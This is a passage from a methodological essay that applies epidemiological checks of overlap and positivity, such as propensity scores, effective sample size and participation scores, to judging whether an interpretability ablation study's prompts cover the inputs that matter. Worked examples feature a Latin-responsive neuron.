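Epidemiologists usually cannot decide who takes a drug, so they work from records of what doctors and patients chose. In those records, some kinds of patient may always take the drug or never take it. To find such gaps, epidemiologists check overlap, the extent to which the treated and untreated groups share the same range of characteristics. In an ablation study, the runs with and without the ablation overlap perfectly because they use the same prompts. But the same checks can compare any two groups, including the study's prompts and the inputs a researcher wants to draw conclusions about.

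### Counting patients in a table

The simplest check is a cross-tabulation. The researcher divides each characteristic into categories and counts the treated and untreated patients in every combination. An empty cell, like the one in the invented sample from Zivich and colleagues, shows a gap in overlap. *Core concepts in pharmacoepidemiology* (2021) notes that such gaps may come from contraindications or a small sample.

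The result depends on where the researcher sets the boundaries between categories. Suppose doctors never give a certain drug to patients aged 75 or over, and a sample contains 200 patients aged 60 to 79.

| Categories | Age | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year bands | 60–69 | 40 | 60 |
| | 70–79 | 20 | 80 |
| Second band split at 75 | 70–74 | 20 | 30 |
| | 75–79 | 0 | 50 |

With ten-year bands, every cell contains patients, so the researcher can see the gap only by splitting the second band at the right age.

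Wide categories hide real gaps in overlap, but dividing patients more finely creates gaps by chance. Dividing 200 patients by single year of age, sex and five hospitals would give 200 cells, most of which would lack treated or untreated patients. Researchers can limit both problems by choosing cut points that matter clinically, but the method is practical only for a few characteristics, because even ten yes-or-no characteristics give 1,024 combinations.

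### Plotting propensity scores

The propensity score reduces many characteristics to one number, the probability that a patient receives the treatment given those characteristics:

$$\pi(z) = \Pr(A=1 \mid Z=z).$$

The researcher trains a model, often a logistic regression, to predict who received the drug. The model gives each patient a score between 0 and 1, and the researcher draws one histogram of the scores for treated patients and another for untreated patients. If the untreated patients' scores range from 0.01 to 0.8 and the treated patients' scores range from 0.2 to 0.9, the untreated patients below 0.2 have no treated counterparts, and the treated patients above 0.8 have no untreated counterparts. Granger, Watkins and colleagues (2020) note in *A review of the use of propensity score diagnostics in papers published* that researchers who use ordinary regression often overlook gaps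 like these.

Wolf, Shabat and Shteingart (2021), in *Positivity Validation Detection and Explainability via Zero Fraction Multi-Hypothesis Testing*, automated reading the plot. Their method divides the scores into 100 bins and marks every bin that contains people from only one group. It then tests whether the other group could be missing from each marked bin by chance, correcting for the number of tests. A decision tree describes the people in the marked bins that chance is unlikely to explain. To try the method, they took data from a software company's email campaign and deleted from the emailed group every customer with an account 1,500 to 1,800 days old and fewer than 50 days since the last email. The method identified the deleted segment.

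The test is meant to detect deterministic violations, but a significant result can't prove that a treatment was impossible. Suppose a bin contains 8 of 1,000 treated patients and none of 1,000 untreated patients. The difference is significant at the 1% level before the correction, but by the rule of three, up to 0.3% of untreated patients could still belong in that bin.

A bigger weakness is that the plot can hide a lack of overlap if the model that produces the scores is wrong. In a study with four groups of equal size, doctors might treat half of the younger women and half of the older men, but none of the older women or younger men. A quarter of each sex and a quarter of each age group then receive the drug, so a logistic regression that includes age and sex but not their interaction gives everyone a score of 0.25. The histograms for treated and untreated patients are identical, even though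 half the patients had no chance of treatment.

### Weights and effective sample size

Many studies use propensity scores to weight patients. A treated patient with score $\pi$ gets the weight $1/\pi$, and an untreated patient gets $1/(1-\pi)$. As with the trial weights described earlier, a treated patient who belongs to a group that rarely gets the drug represents many people, so very large weights suggest poor overlap.

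The effective sample size puts a number on the problem:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2}.$$

Suppose that a study has 298 patients, of whom 198 have a score of 0.5 and 100 have a score of 0.01. On average, 99 patients in the larger group and one in the smaller group receive the drug. If that is what happens, the treated patients consist of 99 people with a weight of 2 and one with a weight of 100, so

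$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{(99 \times 2 + 100)^2}{99 \times 2^2 + 100^2} = \frac{298^2}{10{,}396} \approx 8.5.$$

The weighted average for the 100 treated patients is about as precise as an average of 8.5 equally weighted patients. One patient has a third of the total weight, so the result depends heavily on that patient's outcome.

This check can fail badly when no one in a group is treated. There is a 37% chance that nobody in the smaller group receives the drug. All the treated patients then have a weight of 2, and the effective sample size rises from 8.5 to 99, even though the data contain no information about a third of the population. Ring and Schomaker (2025) point out in *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Positivity Issues* that checking the weights of observed patients is not enough, because a region without patients has no weights to check.

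It helps a little to add up the weights of the treated patients, which should sum to roughly the size of the whole sample if the scores are right. They sum to 298 with the one rare patient and only 198 without that patient. But the sum is noisy. It would have been 398 if two patients in the smaller group had happened to receive the drug.

Researchers often modify large weights. Smit, Krijthe and colleagues (2023), in *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, found 43 studies that used this kind of weighting or a closely related method. Of these, 28 stabilised the weights, which usually means multiplying them by the overall probability of the treatment received. For a treatment given once, this multiplier is the same for all treated patients, so it doesn't change their effective sample size. Eleven studies truncated the weights, replacing any weight above a cap with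 the cap. Ten studies did both.

Truncation makes the effective sample size look much better without adding data. With a cap of 20, the weights in the example sum to 218 and the effective sample size is

$$\frac{218^2}{99 \times 2^2 + 20^2} \approx 60.$$

But the one treated patient from the smaller group now stands in for 20 people instead of 100. If that group responds differently to the drug, the estimate is biased towards the larger group's response.

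### Trimming patients from the study

Trimming removes patients with extreme scores, for example everyone below 0.05 or above 0.95. In the example, this removes the smaller group, and the remaining 198 patients have excellent overlap. It also changes the estimand, because the result is now an average over only those 198 patients. Nethery, Mealli and Dominici (2018) warn that this matters most for studies meant to influence policy, because the people policymakers care about may differ from those who remain.

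It can also be hard to tell which patients trimming has removed, because a rule such as "score below 0.05" doesn't describe them in terms a doctor could use at the bedside. Ter-Minassian, Szlak and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Bias-Driven Stratification for Interpretable Causal Effect Estimation*, identify this as the main drawback of trimming by score. Their alternative splits the sample on whichever characteristic differs most between the treated and untreated groups, repeats this within each part, and leaves out the parts with poor overlap. Since every split uses an ordinary characteristic, the splits also describe the patients to whom the result applies.

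### Simulating the damage

A gap may or may not matter, depending on how the researcher estimates the effect. Petersen, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption*, present the parametric bootstrap as a way to judge how severe the threat is. The procedure has these steps:

1. Fit one model that predicts treatment from the characteristics and another that predicts the outcome from treatment and characteristics.
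2. Treat the fitted models as the truth, and calculate the effect that they imply.
3. Simulate many new datasets of the same size from the models.
4. Apply the planned estimation method to each simulated dataset.
5. Subtract the effect from step 2 from the average of the estimates. The difference is the estimated bias.

Take the 298 patients again, and suppose that the outcome model gives a 10% risk under treatment in the larger group and 50% in the smaller group. If everyone received the drug, the average risk would be

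$$\frac{198 \times 0.1 + 100 \times 0.5}{298} \approx 0.23.$$

In the parametric bootstrap's simulated datasets, a weighted average with weights capped at 20 is about 0.13, which implies a bias of about −0.10. The improved effective sample size does not reflect this bias.

Ring and Schomaker call the bias estimates from this method optimistic. One reason is that the outcome model has to extrapolate to the uncovered group. Suppose that nobody in the smaller group had received the drug, and the model predicted that their risk with it would be 10%, as in the larger group. The simulated truth would then be 0.10, every method would get roughly the right answer, and the estimated bias would be close to zero. The parametric bootstrap measures how badly sparse data affects an estimator if the fitted models are correct, so it can't detect that the models are wrong about patients nobody observed.

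Ring and Schomaker also object that the result applies only to the chosen estimator, so a large bias doesn't show whether the problem lies in the estimator or the data. The method also picks up sparse data unrelated to positivity, and it doesn't identify which patients are missing. They consider the method mainly a warning sign.

### Describing the gap in words

Regression trees can identify those patients. *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses* (2026) uses the positivity regression tree (PoRT) algorithm in a study of childhood exposure to violence. The algorithm starts with the whole sample and finds the cut that best separates exposed from unexposed people, such as an income threshold. It then splits each part again. Researchers normally use such trees for prediction, but PoRT uses them to find subgroups that a reader can understand.

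PoRT first builds a separate tree for each characteristic. It flags a subgroup if it contains at least a share $\alpha$ of the sample and the share of treated or untreated people within it is below $\beta$. It then sets aside the characteristics that define a flagged subgroup and tries pairs of the others. By default, both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 5%, and the search stops at pairs. The childhood study found no violations for the total effect of exposure.

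PoRT found much more in data on barbiturates, a last-resort treatment for high pressure inside the skull. The dataset covered 1,088 intensive-care patients with brain injuries, of whom 124 received them. PoRT flagged nine subgroups, and medical experts judged six of them plausible. The clearest was the 732 patients who had not had osmotherapy, which doctors normally try first. Another was patients aged 75 or over. The original investigators had excluded patients over 70, for whom doctors advise against barbiturates.

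With these descriptions, researchers can write eligibility criteria in advance, as they would for a trial. Excluding the plausible subgroups left only 173 patients and lowered the odds ratio for death from 2.2 to 1.9, a small change given the wide uncertainty around both figures. More than a quarter of the excluded patients had propensity scores above 0.05, so trimming at that score would have kept them. A clinical rule and a score threshold can therefore select noticeably different populations.

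PoRT's results depend on the thresholds chosen. Among patients without high pressure in the skull, 5.1% received barbiturates, just above the 5% bound, so PoRT did not flag this most obvious subgroup directly. It found these patients only in combination with other characteristics, such as a low creatinine level. In a study of kidneys from older or less healthy donors, PoRT flagged no age group when $\beta$ was 1%, recipients under 30 at 5%, and all recipients under 50 at 10%. Researchers should therefore try several settings. The trees can also change a lot after small changes in the data, and a flagged group may reflect either a rule that doctors follow or chance.

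Ring and Schomaker mention a sequential version, sPoRT, for studies that follow patients over time. Gaps are easy to miss in such studies. Suppose patients have a 20% chance of taking a drug at each of four visits, independently of earlier visits. The overlap at each visit looks adequate, but only about one patient in 625 ($0.2^4$, or 0.16%) takes the drug at all four, which leaves few patients for estimating the effect of continuous treatment.

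### Counting nearby patients

The checks so far are for treatments that each patient either receives or doesn't. A neuron's activation can take many values, so it is more like the concentration of a drug in the blood. With a continuous treatment, almost no exact value occurs twice, and most possible values never appear in the dataset. Researchers must rely on patients with similar values, so they have to decide how close those values need to be.

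Ring and Schomaker make that decision explicit. Suppose a researcher asks what would happen if every child in a study had a concentration of 1 mg/L. For each child, the researcher keeps the other characteristics, replaces the observed concentration with 1 mg/L, and counts the real children close to this hypothetical point. A child exactly at that point counts as 1, and a more distant child counts for less.

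Their default is a Gaussian curve, for which the researcher chooses the distance at which a child counts as half. If $h_k$ is this distance for variable $k$, the number of effective data points for hypothetical child $i$ is

$$\mathrm{EDP}_i = \sum_j 2^{-\sum_k \left((x_{jk}-x^{\mathrm{int}}_{ik})/h_k\right)^2}.$$

Here $x_{jk}$ is the observed value for child $j$, and $x^{\mathrm{int}}_{ik}$ is the value for child $i$ after the hypothetical change. A child who differs by one half-distance on a single variable counts as $1/2$, one who differs by that much on each of two variables counts as $1/4$, and one who differs by twice the half-distance on a single variable counts as $1/16$.

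As a rule of thumb, Ring and Schomaker set the half-distance to one standard deviation for characteristics and half a standard deviation for the treatment. They also recommend repeating the check with both values halved. The check produces a box plot of the counts for all the hypothetical children. Where counts are near zero, an estimate would be based on little data.

They applied the method to 58 children with HIV in Zambia and Uganda who were taking the drug efavirenz. Doctors generally aim for a concentration between 1 and 4 mg/L twelve hours after a dose. At 1 mg/L, only four children had fewer than 4 effective data points, and all four had fewer than 1.4. Three of them were the only children in the sample who had not followed the treatment plan. These three had low counts because they had almost no comparable patients at any concentration, not just at 1 mg/L.

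The researchers found a different gap when they also separated children by how quickly they break down the drug. Slow metabolisers had almost no support at 1 mg/L, because on normal doses their concentrations cannot fall that low in twelve hours. Ring and Schomaker suggest asking a more realistic question, such as what would happen if slow metabolisers were set to 4 mg/L and everyone else to 1 mg/L, or if slow metabolisers kept their natural concentrations. Medical experts would have to decide whether either question is useful.

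The main advantage of this check is that it comes before any modelling. It needs no propensity score, and it shows where a region is empty, which the weights do not. However, it can be too pessimistic. In one simulation, both estimation methods did well in a region that lacked one of the two groups because the trend from neighbouring data happened to continue there, which Ring and Schomaker describe as luck.

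The check can also overstate how informative the data are. Ten nearly identical children on one side of the hypothetical point count almost as much as ten spread around it, although they reveal less about how the outcome changes in other directions. When a study has many variables, however, two patients who match on all but one can count as completely dissimilar. One proposed remedy is to combine the variables less strictly, but the result still depends on distances that researchers often have little basis for choosing.

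### The share of people outside the supported range

Bao and Schomaker (2025), in *Feasible Dose–Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations*, start from the range of values that each kind of patient normally has. They estimate the distribution of the treatment given a patient's characteristics $L$, then find the region of highest density that contains a chosen share $\alpha$ of it, such as 95%. Call this region $\mathcal{A}_\alpha(L)$. The non-overlap ratio for a treatment value $a$ is the share of people for whom $a$ lies outside the region:

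$$\tau_\alpha(a) = \Pr\big(a \notin \mathcal{A}_\alpha(L)\big).$$

Suppose that 60% of children normally have concentrations between 0.8 and 4 mg/L, 20% are slow metabolisers with concentrations between 2.5 and 9, and 20% are fast metabolisers with concentrations between 0.3 and 2. A target of 1 mg/L is outside only the slow metabolisers' range, so the ratio is 0.2. At 5 mg/L, the ratio is 0.8, because only the slow metabolisers reach that level.

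A simpler rule, such as calling a value unsupported when its density is below 0.001, would depend on the unit of measurement. A density of 0.5 per mg/L becomes 0.0005 per µg/L, so the same concentration could pass in one unit and fail in the other. A region that contains 95% of the probability covers the same concentrations in either unit.

Bao and Schomaker analysed 83 children from the same trial that Ring and Schomaker used. The ratio was close to zero between about 1 and 3.5 mg/L and rose on both sides of that range. The kernel method had found almost no support for slow metabolisers at 1 mg/L, the lower edge of the range. The two analyses aren't directly comparable because they used different children and characteristics, but a small subgroup can have a complete gap even when the ratio for the whole population is low. Researchers should therefore calculate the ratio separately for each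 subgroup of interest.

The ratio also doesn't reflect how much data there is. The 95% region describes the shape of an estimated distribution, which could come from 20 children or 20,000. Even with perfect data, the region leaves out 5% of the values that patients have. The estimated distribution may also be wrong, especially where data are sparse. The kernel count and the non-overlap ratio are therefore complementary. The kernel count measures how much data is near each person, and the non-overlap ratio measures how many people would have to move outside their usual range.

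Bao and Schomaker propose two responses to a high ratio. The first is trimming. At each concentration, it keeps only the people for whom that concentration is supported. The curve can then describe different people at different concentrations, so a rise in the curve between 1 and 5 mg/L could reflect a change of population instead of an effect of the drug. Trimmed estimates were also unstable in some of their simulations. The second is a feasible dose–response curve, which moves each unsupported person to the nearest supported value. At a target of 1 mg/L in the invented example, slow metabolisers would be moved to 2.5 mg/L. This method keeps everyone in the study and had less bias in the simulations, but its curve shows the result of aiming for a concentration, even though some people may be assigned a different one.

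### A study that withheld a causal claim

In *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance*, Bulbulia, Davis and colleagues (2026) give an unusually clear example of an overlap check changing a conclusion. They followed New Zealanders over six annual survey waves and initially asked what would happen if everyone who did not attend religious services began attending monthly. They adjusted for 62 characteristics of 38,477 non-attenders at the start, but only 2–3% of non-attenders began attending in any year.

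To check support, they divided the probability of each person's observed attendance under the hypothetical policy by its probability in reality. A ratio near 1 means that the policy resembles what people already do. Under "everyone attends", the ratios fell towards 0 because nearly everyone continued to stay away. The researchers published the estimates for that policy in a supplement but told readers not to interpret them as causal.

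They then asked what would happen if each person's probability of not attending were cut to a fifth. For someone with a 97% chance of staying away, that probability would fall to about 19%, so the chance of attending would rise from 3% to 81%. The researchers judged that the data could support an estimate for this policy, but not for a ten-fold reduction. Under the five-fold policy, meaning and purpose rose by 0.085 standard deviations and forgiveness by 0.075, while sleep, anxiety and depression barely changed.

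The difference between supported and unsupported policies is partly a matter of degree. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 3% chance of attending in a single year, and 30 attend. We can then use the ratios as weights to calculate the effective sample size for each policy.

| Policy | Weight of an attender | Weight of a non-attender | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-fold reduction | 17.2 | 0.5 | 110 |
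| Five-fold reduction | 26.9 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Ten-fold reduction | 30.1 | 0.1 | 37 |
| Everyone attends | 33.3 | 0 | 30 |

The real analysis was more complicated, since it covered two years of intervention and probabilities varied between people. But on this simple calculation, the five-fold policy is closer to "everyone attends" than to the two-fold policy. Bulbulia and colleagues acknowledge that under the five-fold policy, most non-attenders would begin attending. Reassuringly, the two-fold policy gave the same pattern with smaller effects, including 0.050 for meaning and purpose and 0.046 for forgiveness.

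Changing the research question after seeing the data can cause serious bias if researchers pick the question that gives the most interesting answer. Ring and Schomaker argue that this kind of check should not cause such bias, because it uses only the treatment and the characteristics, not the outcome. The same argument applies here as long as the outcomes played no part in choosing the new policy.

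### How often researchers check

Few studies are this explicit. Smit and colleagues reviewed 79 intensive-care studies, published between 2005 and 2023, that estimated the effects of treatments that change over time. Of these, 54 (68%) did not mention positivity, 5 (6%) mentioned it without reporting a check, and 20 (25%) reported a check for possible violations. Eleven of those 20 never used the word "positivity", so a search for the term would have missed more than half of the studies that checked.

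Researchers neglected assumptions more often in the 31 studies that used reinforcement learning, a family of machine-learning methods for finding good sequences of decisions. Smit and colleagues point out that these methods rely on the same causal assumptions as the epidemiological methods. Their counts depend on what each paper reported, so some researchers may have checked the assumptions without reporting it.

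Granger and colleagues reviewed 894 medical papers that used propensity scores, published in high-ranking journals between 2014 and 2016. Of these, 187 (20.9%) did not report whether the score had been assessed, and another 21 reported that it had been assessed but not how.

The remaining papers did not necessarily check positivity. The most common checks were hypothesis tests, in 36.6% of papers, and standardised differences, in 34.6%. Both mainly measure balance, which is whether the treated and untreated groups have similar average characteristics after adjustment. 78% of the papers used matching, which pairs treated patients with similar untreated ones and typically drops patients without a partner. If no patient over 75 received the drug, matching would drop the untreated patients over 75. The remaining groups could then be perfectly balanced, and a balance check on them would not show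 that the study had lost its oldest patients.

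## Checking whether a prompt set covers the inputs that matter

A study that has lost its oldest patients can still be useful if readers know who is missing. Researchers who want to apply a trial's results to a wider population therefore compare its participants with that population, much as they would compare treated with untreated patients. Interpretability researchers can compare their prompts with the target distribution in the same way.

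### Participation scores

The participation score is the probability that a person with characteristics $X$ takes part in the study:

$$h(X) = \Pr(S=1 \mid X).$$

Researchers combine the trial's participants and a sample of the target population in one dataset, then train a model to estimate each person's probability of having come from the trial. This score depends on the relative sizes of the two samples. If 1,000 participants perfectly represent the target, everyone's score is 0.5 when the target sample also has 1,000 people and 0.01 when it has 99,000. Researchers can therefore judge representation only from differences in score between people.

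In *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population*, Lu and Basu (2024) estimated these scores for a trial of two treatments for opioid addiction, methadone and buprenorphine. Their target population was 166,270 people receiving medication for opioid addiction in the United States. Of the 1,094 trial participants they analysed, 4 (0.4%) were 65 or older, compared with 2.4% of the target population. About 68% of participants injected drugs, compared with 47% of the target population.

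### Dividing the target into three groups

Lu and Basu use the scores and the trial's entry rules to divide the target population into three groups.

| Group | Who belongs to it | Share of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresented | People who could not join the trial, because they were under 18 or pregnant | 2% |
| Underrepresented | People who could join but had very low scores, such as Black people aged 55–64 who neither injected drugs nor depended on other drugs | 8% |
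| Well-represented | Everyone else | 90% |

In their general definition, a low probability of receiving one of the treatments can also put someone in the first two groups. That condition doesn't apply to ablation studies, because every prompt runs both with and without the ablation.

If $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the shares of the unrepresented, underrepresented and well-represented groups, and $\tau_1$, $\tau_2$ and $\tau_3$ are their average effects, the average effect in the whole target population is

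$$\tau = p_1\tau_1 + p_2\tau_2 + p_3\tau_3.$$

The trial gives a good estimate of $\tau_3$, a poor one of $\tau_2$ and none of $\tau_1$. In the well-represented group, methadone raised the share of patients who completed treatment by 24.9 percentage points. Lu and Basu asked how different the other effects would have to be to overturn this result. If both were −99.6 points, which is −4 times the effect in the well-represented group, the overall average would still be about $0.9 \times 24.9 - 0.1 \times 99.6 = 12.5$ points. Since a completion rate can't fall by more than 100 points, this is close to the worst possible case. The conclusion about the average is therefore secure, but it doesn't show which drug is better for pregnant patients.

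Lu and Basu chose the threshold to produce the 90% in the table. They argue that representation is relative, since overrepresenting some people means underrepresenting others. A stricter threshold can make the estimate for the well-represented group more precise, but estimates for a larger part of the population then depend on assumptions. A claim that a study represents 90% of its target population means little unless the researchers explain how they chose the threshold.

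Scores can also miss gaps in characteristics that nobody measured. *Overlap Violations in External Validity* (Huang, 2024) describes a programme that gave cash grants to young adults in Northern Uganda. Among applicants, a grant increased vocational training by 337 hours. After weighting by characteristics such as age, gender, education and assets, the estimate for the rest of Northern Uganda was 207 hours. But everyone in the experiment had completed an application and passed a screening, while the target population included people without the motivation to apply. Measuring motivation would have revealed that these people were missing, but no weighting of the applicants could represent them.

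### Describing who is missing

Participation scores identify gaps, but researchers also need to describe the missing people and decide whether their absence matters. Parikh, Ross and colleagues (2024) argue in *Who Are We Missing?* that earlier checks do neither well. The simplest check compares the trial's average with the target population's, one characteristic at a time. It can flag a characteristic unrelated to how well the treatment works, and it can miss combinations of characteristics. For example, a prompt set could contain the right shares of French text and legal text but no French legal text.

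Parikh and colleagues look instead at what makes the estimated average effect imprecise. Apart from a constant, one term in its variance is

$$\frac{(\tau(x) - \tau)^2}{h(x)},$$

where $\tau(x)$ is the effect for people with characteristics $x$. Suppose that the effect in some group differs from the average by 3 units. The term is 18 if the group's participation score is 0.5, and 900 if the score is 0.01. If the group's effect equals the average, the term is 0 at either score. A shortage of participants therefore matters most where the treatment works differently, although random variation in outcomes also makes estimates for small groups imprecise.

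Their method, called ROOT, searches for a rule that keeps some people and drops others so as to make the estimate as precise as possible:

1. Choose a characteristic at random and split the people at its midpoint.
2. Keep or drop each part, normally making whichever choice most reduces the variance of the overall estimate.
3. Accept the split only if the overall variance falls, then split each part again until a random draw ends the branch.
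4. Grow about 5,000 such trees, select the best 5 to 15, and let them vote on whether to keep each person.
5. Summarise the votes in one small tree that a reader can follow.

The random choices help because dropping one group changes the value of dropping another, so always taking the split that looks best can lead to a poor tree. The "R" in ROOT stands for *Rashomon*, a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event, because several trees can be almost equally good while describing the missing people differently. In simulations, small trees were hard to produce when many characteristics affected how well the treatment worked.

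ROOT calculates the variance from the trial's participants, so a group with no participants adds nothing to the total and ROOT misses it. Parikh and colleagues assume that everyone in the target has some chance of joining, so the only problem groups they consider are those with too few participants. This limitation matters for prompt sets, so a researcher should look for empty groups first.

In *Characterizing Underrepresentation when Generalizing Causal Survival Estimates*, Liu, McGrath and colleagues (2026) extended the method to studies that follow people over time. They applied it to a trial that randomly offered federal job training to disadvantaged adults. For all eligible adults in the United States, they estimated that training raised the chance of finding work within 24 months by 2.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −10.5 to 15.9. The method then removed 46.3% of the target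 population, mostly people with higher earnings or more education than typical trial participants. The new interval was 60% narrower, from −1.9 to 8.6.

The new interval applies to only about half of the original target population and still includes zero. It also doesn't account for the researchers' use of the data to decide whom to remove. Liu and colleagues recommend describing the removed groups alongside the result, so that readers don't apply the narrower interval to the whole population.

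### A coverage check for prompts

An ablation study could adapt these ideas in five steps:

1. Name the target distribution. "All user traffic" is too vague if the logs leave out some customers, languages or long conversations, so state the source and the period.
2. Run the model normally on a large random sample of the target, and record the prompts on which the component fires.
3. Sort those prompts into contexts in which the component might have different effects, such as court opinions and botany.
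4. For each context, count the study prompts on which the component also fires.
5. Report the ablation effect for each context, with the context's share of all firings and the number of study prompts behind the estimate. If there are none, leave the effect blank.

The check covers only firing prompts. Many court opinions contain no Latin, so counting every study prompt in a context would overstate coverage. Checking firing prompts is enough under zero ablation if silence means an activation of exactly 0. Otherwise, the researcher also needs to check the coverage of silent prompts.

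Step 2 takes relatively little compute because a single run of the model can record every component, while ablating each component takes a separate run. With 10,000 components and 100,000 prompts, a researcher would need 100,000 normal runs to find all the firings, and another billion runs to ablate each component separately on every prompt.

Anyone who can run the model on user traffic can also run ablations on that traffic. If the outcome needs no special preparation, as with next-token loss, the researcher can ablate the component on a random sample of the prompts where it fires. The study prompts then come from the target distribution, which prevents most coverage problems. But user traffic doesn't include the chosen wrong answers needed for a logit difference or the matched pairs needed for many patching experiments, so researchers tend to use templates instead. They may also have access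 to activation records but not to the private conversations, in which case they can't run ablations on those conversations.

The third step is the hardest to do well. As with age bands, broad contexts can hide gaps, and narrow ones leave too few prompts in each. A researcher may also not know which contexts to look for. Dehghankar and Asudeh (2024), in *Mining the Minoria*, study this problem for datasets without group labels. They search for directions along which the data are highly skewed, since a small group may lie in the long tail. They describe this as only one possible solution, and warn that a method can miss a small group because the dataset contains too few of its members.

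Sorting by topic alone could repeat the problem from Uganda. Suppose every study prompt is a single message, but a fifth of the firings in user traffic come late in long conversations. Each topic could look well covered even though the study contains no long conversations. Researchers should therefore also compare properties such as language, length, the position of the firing and whether the prompt is part of a longer exchange.

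### An example with three contexts

Suppose a neuron responds to Latin in general and fires on 1,000 of 100,000 randomly chosen user prompts. A researcher sorts these firings into three contexts and compares them with an existing study that measured the next word's logit as its outcome.

| Context | Firings in the traffic sample | Share of firings | Study prompts on which the neuron fires | Average effect |
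|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal documents | 600 | 60% | 300 | 5 logits |
| Medical notes | 300 | 30% | 4 | 2 logits |
| Plant descriptions | 100 | 10% | 0 | Unknown |

Pooling the firing prompts from the study and the traffic sample gives a participation score of $300/900$, or 0.33, for legal documents. The score is $4/304$, or 0.013, for medical notes and 0 for plant descriptions. Legal documents are therefore well represented, medical notes are underrepresented and plant descriptions are unrepresented.

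The simple average over the study's 304 firing prompts is 4.96 logits, because nearly all of them are legal. Weighting each context by its share of firings in traffic gives

$$0.1\,\tau_1 + 0.3 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 5 = 3.6 + 0.1\,\tau_1,$$

where $\tau_1$ is the unknown effect in plant descriptions. If the neuron does nothing there, the average effect given firing is 3.6 logits. For the study's 4.96 to be right, the effect in plant descriptions would have to be 13.6 logits.

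The researcher could instead report an average for the covered contexts only, which is $3.6/0.9 = 4$ logits. This is a legitimate result for 90% of the firings. Presenting it as the average for all firings would introduce a bias of

$$\tau_{\mathrm{covered}} - \tau = q\,(\tau_{\mathrm{covered}} - \tau_{\mathrm{missing}}),$$

where $q$ is the missing share. If the neuron does nothing in plant descriptions, the bias is $0.1 \times 4 = 0.4$ logits. Huang's analysis separates bias into similar parts, the share of people left out and how much leaving them out changes the effect. The traffic sample supplies the first part here, but the second requires prompts from the missing context or an assumption about them.

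The estimate for medical notes is also imprecise. If effects within a context have a standard deviation of 2 logits, the standard error is about 0.12 for legal documents and 1 for medical notes. With four prompts, the 95% interval for medical notes runs from about −1.2 to 5.2 logits, which is too wide to show whether the neuron helps there. Adding 96 medical prompts would reduce the standard error for medical notes to 0.2, while adding 96 legal prompts would barely change either standard error.

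The traffic sample can miss contexts too. By the rule of three, a context that appears in none of the 1,000 sampled firings could still account for up to about 0.3% of all firings in the traffic. Those rare firings might include the cases a safety researcher cares about most. If so, the researcher should name those cases as a separate target instead of relying on their share of ordinary traffic.

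### Comparing whole prompts with a classifier

It might seem better to avoid choosing contexts altogether and compare every measurable feature of the study prompts with every feature of the target. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, explain why this becomes very demanding. They examine strict overlap, which requires every propensity score to stay a fixed distance from 0 and 1:

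$$\eta \leq \Pr(A=1 \mid X) \leq 1-\eta.$$

Suppose we mix equal numbers of prompts from the study and from user traffic, and let $A=1$ mean that a prompt comes from the study and $A=0$ that it comes from user traffic. With $\eta = 0.1$, strict overlap means that nobody could look at a prompt from this mix and be more than 90% sure which source it came from.

This is a condition on each prompt, but it limits how far the two groups can differ as a whole. Suppose that the prompts have $p$ independent features, each with a variance of 1. For an equal mix, D'Amour and colleagues' result implies

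$$\text{average difference in means} \leq \sqrt{\frac{1}{p}\left(\frac{1}{\eta(1-\eta)} - 4\right)}.$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, the limit is 0.27 standard deviations for 100 features and 0.027 for 10,000. Thousands of features that each give only a small clue about a prompt's origin can together make the origin almost certain. Real text features are correlated, which can loosen this limit considerably if most of the variation lies in a few directions.

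A second result, which doesn't depend on correlations, is that under strict overlap no classifier can correctly identify the source of more than a share $1-\eta$ of the prompts. The best possible classifier picks the more likely source for each prompt, and under strict overlap that source has a probability of at most $1-\eta$. If a classifier separates an equal mix of study prompts and user traffic with 99% accuracy, $\eta$ can be at most 0.01. The researcher should measure accuracy on prompts that weren't used in training, since the classifier could have memorised the training prompts.

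Trimming would not fix such a study. D'Amour and colleagues prove that the share of prompts with scores between $\tilde\eta$ and $1-\tilde\eta$ is at most the best classifier's error rate divided by $\tilde\eta$. With an error rate of 1%, at most 10% of the prompts can have scores between 0.1 and 0.9, so trimming to that range would discard at least 90% of them.

### Only missing target inputs do harm

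A 99% accurate classifier does not prove that a study is useless, because strict overlap is a two-sided condition and ablation studies need only one side. *Identification strategies for combining an experimental study with external data* (Ung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that positivity of participation concerns only the kinds of people found in the target population, so the trial may also include people unlike anyone there. The requirement reverses when researchers use outside data to supplement a trial, because the target is then the trial's own population.

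Suppose a study has 75,000 prompts, of which 73,500 are arithmetic questions from a template that users never write and 1,500 are a random sample of user traffic. A classifier could label the template questions as study prompts and everything else as traffic. On an equal mix of study prompts and traffic, it would be right 99% of the time, even though the study's random sample covers every part of the traffic in the correct proportions. The template questions waste computing time but do no harm if the researcher leaves them out of the average for user traffic.

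A classifier can also give false reassurance. Suppose a researcher randomly samples user traffic but removes every prompt containing Latin, which appears in 1% of the traffic. On an equal mix of study prompts and user traffic, the best possible classifier is right only 50.5% of the time, barely better than guessing, even though the study contains none of the prompts on which a Latin neuron fires.

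Both problems arise because the classifier is trained on all the prompts, most of which have nothing to do with the neuron. Counting firings would show that the Latin-free study has none. If a study contains firing prompts, the researcher can train the classifier on firing prompts only, then look for traffic prompts that it confidently separates from the study's. These prompts may share a context that the researcher didn't think to list. High accuracy is still only a warning, since the classifier might rely on punctuation or another detail that doesn't change the neuron's effect.

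### Matching prompts by activation

D'Amour and colleagues discuss two ways to replace a long list of characteristics with a summary. Each needs an extra assumption.

One approach is to check overlap on a summary of everything that influenced which prompts entered the study. If the study sampled prompts from user traffic at rates that depended only on document type, the researcher needs to check overlap only on document type. Researchers can easily satisfy this assumption by choosing their own sampling rule. In the Latin example, the researcher could draw 100 firing prompts at random from each context in the traffic sample. Each firing prompt would then have a known, nonzero chance of entering the study: 1 in 6 for legal prompts, 1 in 3 for medical prompts, and certainty for plant descriptions.

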